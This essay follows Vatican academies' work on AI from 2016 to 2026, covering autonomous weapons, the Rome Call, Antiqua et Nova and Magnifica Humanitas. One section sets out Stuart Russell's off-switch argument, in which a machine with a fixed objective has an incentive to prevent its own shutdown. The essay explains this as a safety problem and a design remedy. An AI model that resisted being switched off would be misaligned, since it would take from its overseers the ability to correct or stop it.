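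Later Vatican-linked texts have also opposed treating robots as persons, but for a more practical reason. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes Leo XIV in October 2026 as saying that "machines are tools, not persons". He warned that giving them legal personhood could hide who is responsible and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". This argument doesn't depend on whether robots have souls. It doesn't resolve Archer's question, though, because legal personhood is a different matter, which companies have even though they aren't thought capable of friendship.

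### Weapons and regulation

In 2016 the signatories warned of an arms race and asked for outside boards to evaluate military technology, but they proposed no limits on weapons. The 2021 introduction calls for new international security rules and opposes deploying lethal autonomous weapons that operate without supervision. It argues that a person must always be accountable so that courts can enforce the laws of war.

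Gregory Reichberg and Henrik Syse, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, examine the moral case in detail. They begin with the best argument for weapons that choose their own targets. Soldiers commit many crimes out of fear, anger or revenge, and a machine has none of these. They then set out three replies:

- **Emotion helps moral judgment.** Pity can stop a soldier from firing when the rules would permit it.
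- **Being killed by a machine is an offence against human dignity**, because nobody has considered the victim as a person.
- **Military honour depends on shared risk**, which disappears when one side sends only robots.

The replies are not equally strong. Artillery crews and drone pilots already kill from safety, so the argument about shared risk would also condemn much of modern war. The dignity argument would similarly condemn landmines, though many countries have banned those. The argument about emotion is harder to dismiss, but it depends partly on whether emotion leads soldiers to spare more civilians than it leads them to kill. Reichberg and Syse end with mixed teams of soldiers and machines, where they think the soldiers' character and training matter most.

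At the 2019 conference, Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations, called for rules against lethal autonomous weapons and against the political use of people's personal data, according to *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (2019), a notice from VCDNP, the Vienna disarmament centre where she worked. She also wanted "red lines" that no state or other group should cross. In her chapter, she assumes that the robotics industry will not regulate itself adequately. This is a clear break with 2016, when the signatories, two of them from large AI companies, had welcomed in-house ethics boards.

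The effectiveness of red lines depends on whether compliance can be checked. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that needs a person's approval to fire may no longer need it after a software update. Kane's proposal for common definitions would be a necessary first step, since states cannot verify a ban on "autonomy" before they agree on what the word covers.

### The plenaries of 2024 and 2026

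The Pontifical Academy of Sciences put both AI and the Anthropocene in the title of its September 2024 plenary. The programme gave AI one main session, late on the second day, chaired by Singer. Hassabis, by then a member of the Academy, was to speak on "Using AI to accelerate scientific discovery". The chemist Frances Arnold was to follow with a talk on the forces changing science. Maria Dignum, a specialist in responsible AI who sat on a UN advisory body, was to give a talk titled "Beyond the AI hype". The other scheduled speakers were a lawyer on brain-machine interfaces and a physicist on quantum materials. The organisers asked for talks of no more than 15 minutes.

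The order of speakers gave prominence to AI as a tool for science. Other sessions did the same, with talks on marine research, drug-resistant bacteria and ageing muscle. Both opening speakers had ties to Google. Hassabis ran its AI laboratory, and Arnold sat on the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Both had obvious scientific reasons to be there, but Dignum's was the only talk title in the session that suggested scepticism about AI itself.

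The evening before, the French and German embassies to the Holy See organised a separate panel on regulation with the Academy and the Vatican's department for culture and education. Hassabis and Arnold were also on that panel, with a European Commission adviser, the head of a French technology foundation and the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf.

Pope Francis's greeting put more weight on the dangers. In *Address of Pope Francis to the Plenary Assembly*, Francis (2024) hoped that AI would help medicine and the environment but worried about children, vulnerable adults and the manipulation of voters and consumers. He was pleased that the Academy was working "to propose appropriate regulations". The programme, with its one evening panel, only modestly supports that description. The Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2024) presents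 the greeting as a prepared text "to be considered as delivered", so Francis may not have read it aloud.

The next plenary, on "The Future of Science in a Changing World", ended on 25 September 2026. Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo calls for ‘responsible and discerning approach’ to AI, climate change* links to the programme but covers only the papal address. No final statement has been found, so the academicians' own conclusions about AI are unknown.

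In the address, Leo XIV added cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and AI's use of energy and water to the familiar list of risks, before turning to climate change. His most interesting remark was that every technology reflects "a particular understanding of the human person". In 2016 Hassabis had called technology neutral, and the organisers of the 2024 plenary had opened their programme with a passage in which Francis said that whether AI does good or harm depends on how it is used. Leo's remark is closer to the 2016 warning about value functions, because it places some of the responsibility on a system's designers.

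### Russell's record

Russell is not among the signatories the Pontifical Academy of Sciences printed in 2016 or the speakers listed in the 2024 programme, and he wrote no chapter of the 2021 book. Von Braun and colleagues cite his 2019 book twice in their introduction, beside a remark on whether robots could be persons and for an overview of how AI systems learn rules from examples. Neither citation concerns the argument he is best known for. He could have attended in 2018 or 2019 without writing a chapter, but there is no evidence that he did.

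Russell's documented work with Vatican bodies began in 2025. The Fratelli Tutti Foundation, a Vatican foundation, convened a group of AI experts before its World Meeting on Human Fraternity, with the journalist Riccardo Luna as coordinator. After several online meetings, most of the members met on 11 September in the offices that look after St Peter's Basilica and argued over the text of their appeal line by line. According to *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (LeggeZero, 2025), a newsletter by one of the members, Russell attended in person with Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, while Geoffrey Hinton took part online.

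Boersch counts sixteen members in *What I Learned About Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican*, but *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, by Benanti, Bengio and colleagues, lists at least seventeen drafters, including Russell. Boersch, an investor, had expected to talk mostly about opportunities and was surprised that the scientists concentrated on the risks. He did not agree with every recommendation, and the sharpest discussions were about defence.

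The result was *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal to Leo XIV and world leaders. The appeal called for no development of superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public clearly consented. It also called for a binding treaty, an oversight body with enforcement powers, a ban on machines making life-and-death decisions, and a right to live without AI. These demands go well beyond anything in the Academy's 2016 statement.

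The Academy had no visible part in it. The drafters called themselves "an independent roundtable". Religion News Service listed the promoters of the wider event as the foundation, the basilica and an organisation called Be Human.

Russell returned to the Vatican on 30 October 2026 for a one-day dialogue on the future of AI, hosted this time by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs. Leo XIV addressed the participants (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). Russell said that the leading developers were trying to build superhuman machines while admitting that success might kill everyone. "We must turn aside from this trajectory before it is too late," he added, in a statement quoted in Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*.

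### Fixed objectives and uncertain machines

Russell explains the reasoning behind that warning in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on controlling AI (listed in SCAI's conference biography, *Stuart Russell*). He argues that any objective engineers write down will leave out something people care about, and that a capable machine will sacrifice what is missing whenever that raises its score. Even without an instinct for survival, the machine will also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off. Both problems get worse as the machine becomes more capable.

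Russell's remedy is a machine that aims to satisfy people's preferences, starts out unsure what they are, and learns about them from how people behave. Such a machine has a reason to let itself be switched off, as an example from the book shows. A robot is considering a plan whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. If it goes ahead, the expected value is +10. If it asks first, the owner will stop it in the 40% of cases where the plan is bad, for a value of 0, and let it continue in the other 60%, where the average value is +30. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is better than 10.

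In general, if U is the unknown value of the plan and E means the expected value:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value the robot can expect if the owner decides, and the right side is the most it can expect if it decides alone, by acting or switching itself off. The two are equal only when the robot is already sure whether the plan is good or bad. A machine with a fixed objective is always sure of this, so it gains nothing by letting the owner decide.

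The 2016 signatories had seen part of the problem when they said that value functions "require special attention", which suggests that designers should check an objective more carefully before using it. Russell thinks checking cannot be enough, because the list of things people care about is endless. He and three Berkeley colleagues had published a mathematical analysis of the off switch days before the workshop met. Yet the 2025 appeal he helped write is closer to the signatories' approach, since it asks for "new objectives and metrics" and does not mention uncertainty.

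Russell's solution has limits. It assumes that the owner usually knows what is good for her. With the numbers above, the robot does better by not asking if she gives the wrong answer more than about 31% of the time. The robot also has less reason to ask as it learns her preferences. This is fine if it has learned them correctly, but if it has become certain of something false, it will again pursue a fixed objective that is wrong. A system used by millions of people also has to weigh their preferences against each other, which is both a political and a technical question.

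## How does the Academy's work relate to the Rome Call and to papal teaching?

The Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that companies, governments and religious leaders have signed, came from the Pontifical Academy for Life. The Academy of Sciences neither wrote nor launched it. Both academies have had seats on a Vatican commission on AI since May 2026, but the Academy of Sciences has had little visible influence on papal teaching about AI. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 text on AI, the only clear trace of the Academy is a footnote citing a speech that Pope Francis gave to its members. Its role in Church teaching on the environment is much easier to see.

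### Two academies, two kinds of text

*The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, from the Arms Control Association, credits the Rome Call to the Holy See and then turns immediately to the Academy of Sciences and its descent from Galileo's academy. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the Academy wrote the Call.

| | Academy of Sciences | Academy for Life |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Progress of mathematics and the natural sciences | Bioethics and the defence of human life |
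| Members | Up to 80 scientists, usually for life | Scholars from several fields, on five-year terms under the 2016 statutes |
| Religious conditions | None | Any religion, but members undertake to defend human life in line with Church teaching |
| Method on AI | Workshops at which specialists present research | Assemblies, followed by agreements with companies, governments and other religions |
| Main AI text | A statement of findings, in the participants' names | A pledge that outsiders can sign |

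The Rome Call is harder to check than the Academy's 2016 statement because it is a pledge rather than a finding. Anyone can compare the statement with what AI systems later did, but checking the pledge requires knowing how the signatories built and sold their products, and companies keep most of that information private.

### From bioethics to algorithms

Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Academy for Life, explained the academy's interest in AI to reporters on 25 February 2020. According to the Vatican's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020), Francis had asked the academy to look beyond its traditional subjects, such as abortion, euthanasia and stem cells, to new technologies including robotics. The academy took up the protection of life in a technological age in 2017 and "roboethics", the ethics of robots, in 2019. It then held a workshop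 on AI in ethics, law and health on 26 and 27 February 2020. Paglia added that people who worked in the field had asked the academy to get involved.

Paglia listed nuclear war, ecological collapse and an "explosion of intelligence" among the ways humanity could now destroy itself, but did not explain what he meant by the last. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and member of the academy, told the same reporters that AI would not bring the apocalypse but "may lead to the end of the middle class", because it automates thinking and so threatens office work.

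Benanti also proposed a remedy he called "algorithm-ethics". He said that machines also choose by values, but that theirs are numbers, so people have to find a way to express good and bad as numbers a machine can use. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system scores each plan by how many patients the hospital treats in a day. The designers could add a penalty for every hour a very sick person waits. They would still have to decide how many extra routine appointments would justify making that person wait another hour, and the system would ignore anything they left out. The 2016 statement had raised concerns about value functions for much the same reason, and Stuart Russell thinks no list of what matters can be complete. Benanti was more hopeful that ethics could be written into the code.

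### What signing the Rome Call means

The Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government's innovation ministry were the first to sign the Rome Call, on 28 February 2020. Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders* lists the Call's six principles. AI systems should be explainable (transparency), take everyone's needs into account (inclusion), have people who answer for them (accountability), avoid bias (impartiality), work dependably (reliability) and protect users' data (privacy).

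The Rome Call recommends that people know when they are dealing with a machine and that schools overhaul their curricula so that nobody is left behind. It also calls for new regulation to promote transparency, especially for facial recognition, as Catholic News Agency reported at the time.

Benanti said the companies had committed to putting ethical principles into the AI products they "develop, sell and implement". The Call has no inspector, deadline or penalty. It is also not Church doctrine. Paglia told reporters that it was "not an official text of the Academy" but a set of shared commitments that the academy had proposed.

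One criticism of the Call is that a company can sign it and carry on as before. This is hard to dismiss in Microsoft's case, because the company had already published six principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. These match the Call's almost one for one, so signing committed the company to little that it had not already promised. The signatories also had something to gain from the association. In the week of the signing, the Holy See's children's hospital in Rome announced that it would work with IBM on an AI database for research on brain tumours and rare diseases. There is no sign that one deal depended on the other, and Paglia said that the academy was not sponsoring anyone or entering exclusive partnerships. But it is harder for the academy to hold a company to its promises if a sister institution needs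 that company's help.

Paglia answered that the first signatures were a beginning, and that the academy hoped to draw in public bodies, charities and more companies. Cisco and Salesforce later joined, and representatives of 11 religious traditions held a signing ceremony in Hiroshima in July 2024. But religious leaders don't sell AI, so their signatures are endorsements and commit nobody to changing a product. A longer list also doesn't show that any signatory has complied. The better defence is that the drafters asked for regulation, which suggests that they did not expect promises to be enough.

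Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, Paglia's successor, told a conference in May 2026 that the Call had found "very strong confirmation" in the current debate, according to the Rome Call's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026). His academy had organised the conference with a branch of the consulting firm Deloitte. The principles may well look wiser now than in 2020, but that doesn't answer the question of enforcement.

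### *Antiqua et Nova*

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025) was the first long Vatican text devoted to AI. Two departments of the Holy See's central administration, the dicasteries for doctrine and for culture and education, issued it two weeks after Francis approved it on 14 January 2025. It is a doctrinal note, which carries less weight than an encyclical but much more than a statement by scientists.

*Antiqua et Nova* argues that "intelligence" means different things in people and in machines. In a person it involves the body, feelings, relationships and moral sense, and it includes a desire for truth. Engineers judge a machine's intelligence only by whether it produces the right responses. The document therefore concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but does not have "the ability to think". A footnote adds that even a future artificial general intelligence that seemed truly intelligent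 would still be only functional.

Because of that footnote, no test of behaviour can refute the central claim, whatever the next model can do. For the same reason, the claim can't help anyone predict what that model will do. The document also says that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, and that claim could turn out to be wrong.

Stanislas Dehaene, who organised the Academy's first AI meeting in 2016, had taken nearly the opposite position there. He thinks that consciousness consists of certain computations, and that a machine could in principle carry them out. The Vatican note treats this view, which philosophers call functionalism, as reductive, so Church teaching went against the organiser's view on the subject that participants had discussed most.

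### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), is about 42,000 words long. He dated it 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers, and presented it ten days later.

Its best-known demand is that people "disarm" AI. In the text that the Vatican (2026) press office issued for the presentation, Leo acknowledged that the word was strong and said he had chosen it deliberately. He had heard about weapons that were almost beyond human control, and about algorithms that used prejudiced data to block people's access to health care and jobs. The word suits the weapons much better than the algorithms. A government can disarm a drone by removing the weapon or putting a person in charge of firing it. It is less clear what it would mean to disarm a program that sorts job applications, though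 Leo seems to want applicants to be able to challenge the result and find someone responsible for it.

Leo teaches that people must guide AI, change it and, where necessary, refuse to use it in particular ways. He also wants public debate to include people outside the industry. The Arms Control Association, in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reads the encyclical as urging governments, developers and citizens not to leave the main decisions to a technological elite.

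Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and one of that elite, said from the platform at the presentation that developers do not fully know what goes on inside their systems, according to the Sunday Examiner's *'The artificial intelligence should be disarmed'* (2026). His admission supports Leo's case for caution, since it is hard to guarantee the behaviour of something its makers only partly understand. The occasion also gave Anthropic some of the pope's prestige.

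On work, Leo quotes the bishops of the United States, who hold that a job is "not merely a source of income". People also form friendships, learn responsibility and discover their vocation at work (Aleteia, 2026). This view goes further than that of the 2016 signatories, who worried about lost jobs and the fair sharing of AI's revenues. If the bishops are right, people who lose their jobs could be worse off even if a government replaced all their wages.

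### The commission and the October meeting

Days before the presentation, the Holy See announced an Interdicasterial Commission to coordinate its work on AI. The Vatican's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026), the written record of Leo's decision, gives one seat each to four Vatican departments and three academies (the Academy for Life, the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Social Sciences). The department for human development, which Cardinal Turkson once ran, coordinates the commission for the first year. The pope may then renew its term or give the job to another member, so the Academy of Sciences could one day coordinate the commission.

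The commission's job is to share information and help its members work together, including on how the Holy See uses AI. Its founding text gives it no power to settle doctrine or make rules for anyone outside. Still, the academicians now have a regular way to tell the doctrine department when a draft describes the technology incorrectly.

The Academy for Life remained the more active of the two. At the meeting with AI scientists that it co-hosted on 30 October 2026, Leo XIV gave the participants five points:

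1. **The future of AI is still open.** People choose it, and a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose effects nobody can properly predict or control.
2. **Machines are tools, not persons.** They have no body and do not live through joy or pain.
3. **People must keep certain decisions.** These include the use of force, but also decisions about liberty, such as putting someone on a list of suspects.
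4. **AI should serve the common good**, with its benefits going especially to those who need them most.
5. **Principles need institutions.** Many of the right principles are already familiar, so the urgent need is for shared standards, independent supervision and ways to put harm right.

The fifth point comes closest to a papal criticism of the Rome Call, though Leo did not present it as one, because if the principles are already known, another list of them adds little. Many safety researchers would welcome the first point, but it is milder than the 2025 appeal that Russell helped to draft. Leo spoke of refusing some applications of AI, while the appeal called for holding back superintelligence itself.

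### Where the Academy's influence shows

Footnotes are the easiest place to look for influence. *Antiqua et Nova*, in the Vatican press office's edition (Vatican, 2025), cites Francis's September 2024 address to the Academy's plenary in note 85. It cites his 2020 address to the Academy for Life in four notes and his 2023 address to the Minerva Dialogues, a Vatican forum with people from the technology industry, in seven. All these notes cite the pope's own words, and the academies were only his audience.

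*Antiqua et nova* does not appear to cite the Academy's own AI statements or proceedings. It does cite secular experts, including the computing pioneers Alan Turing and John McCarthy and a UN advisory body on AI, so there was no rule against using scientists' work. It also twice refers readers to a book by a research group at the Vatican's culture department. That group's work was probably more useful for a theological account of AI than a 500-word statement by neuroscientists.

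The available counts suggest a similar pattern in the notes to *Magnifica Humanitas*. InfoVaticana's *The citations of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) sorts the 224 notes by author and lists neither academy, though *Antiqua et Nova* appears several times. The tally is rough, since it attributes about 35 citations to Francis, while Aleteia counted 55. It would also list any speech he gave to either academy under his name.

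Advice can also reach a pope without being cited in his writings. When the radio programme Science Friday explored how Leo had arrived at his views, it asked the anthropologist Marcelo Suárez-Orozco, a member of the Academy of Social Sciences, to describe what advising a pope is like (*Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, and the Vatican science advisors* (2026)). Members of the Academy of Sciences may have advised Leo as well, but nobody has documented it.

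Papal teaching on the environment offers a comparison. The Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Social Sciences held a joint workshop on sustainability in May 2014, a year before Francis published *Laudato Si'*, his encyclical on the subject. The speakers who presented the encyclical in June 2015 included Turkson, whose department had worked on the draft, and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a climate scientist whom Francis had just appointed to the Academy of Sciences. Schellnhuber's role links the Academy to the presentation of the finished text, but does not prove that any particular sentence came from the Academy. At the AI presentation in 2026, by contrast, the expert who caught the press's attention came from a company.

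The state of the science probably explains part of the difference. By 2014 climate researchers had decades of measurements and broadly agreed on the main cause of warming, so academicians could summarise the findings for a pope. AI researchers disagree about how their technology will develop, and very few academicians work on it.

### The Castel Gandolfo assembly

There is no evidence that the Academy of Sciences helped organise the July 2026 meeting on AI and nuclear weapons, although reporters called it a Vatican summit. Catholic University of America's *Professor Helps Draft Global Declaration on AI and Nuclear Weapons* names the Domus Communis Foundation as the organiser and the university as a sponsor. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) adds that Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, was an organising partner.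 A fuller list of partners might include the Academy, which would have been a natural choice because it convened the scientists who issued a declaration on preventing nuclear war in 1982.

The Vatican's role was to host the first two days in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome. The participants signed the Rome Declaration at Rome's City Hall on 16 July. More than 200 people took part, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI*. The Salesian Bulletin's *War and AI* (2026) puts the number of Nobel laureates at 30.

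The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) says that the world missed a chance to avoid living in permanent fear of nuclear weapons. Its signatories want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the running of nuclear forces. One danger is that if software shortens the time between a warning and a launch, officers have less time to discover that the warning is false. Negotiators would have to agree on what counts as "reckless", since every nuclear power will regard its own use of AI as careful.

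Papal teaching plainly influenced the assembly, which its organisers presented as a response to *Magnifica Humanitas* (Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026)). Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Academy for Life, was the Vatican official who commented on the declaration in Rome Reports' *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*.

### Allies and doubters

People who worry about advanced AI have reasons to seek the pope's support. He has a worldwide following and diplomats in most capitals, and he doesn't sell AI models. After the October meeting, Catholic Culture reported in a headline that an MIT physics professor, presumably Max Tegmark, had praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership". Tegmark reportedly made a more direct appeal at the Casina Pio IV in 2024, when he asked the Church to oppose building superintelligence. Neither the text of that appeal nor the name of the host has come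 to light, and the venue alone does not show that it was an Academy event.

So far, influence seems to have run mainly from safety researchers to the Vatican. The researchers have helped write appeals, and Leo has taken up some of their concerns about control. No AI company is known to have changed its plans because of a papal text or a statement by either academy.

Some Catholics doubt that a pope should write about technology in such detail. A critic in the Daily Compass complained that *Magnifica Humanitas* was more than three times as long as *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII discussed trade unions without explaining how they worked. The critic argued that long technical passages make papal teaching "more fragile and open to challenge".

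*Antiqua et Nova* gives the critic some support. It describes translating, classifying images and answering questions as jobs for "narrow" systems, each with its own specific task, though single models could already do all three when the note appeared. A scientific academy could have caught this mistake in draft. But the mistake doesn't undermine the moral argument about weapons, because who should answer for a killing does not depend on how many tasks one model can perform.

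Doubts about the pope's effect are harder to answer. In October, Leo asked the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He can make refusal more embarrassing, but a ban would do little unless the states that build the weapons joined, and those states have military reasons to keep them.
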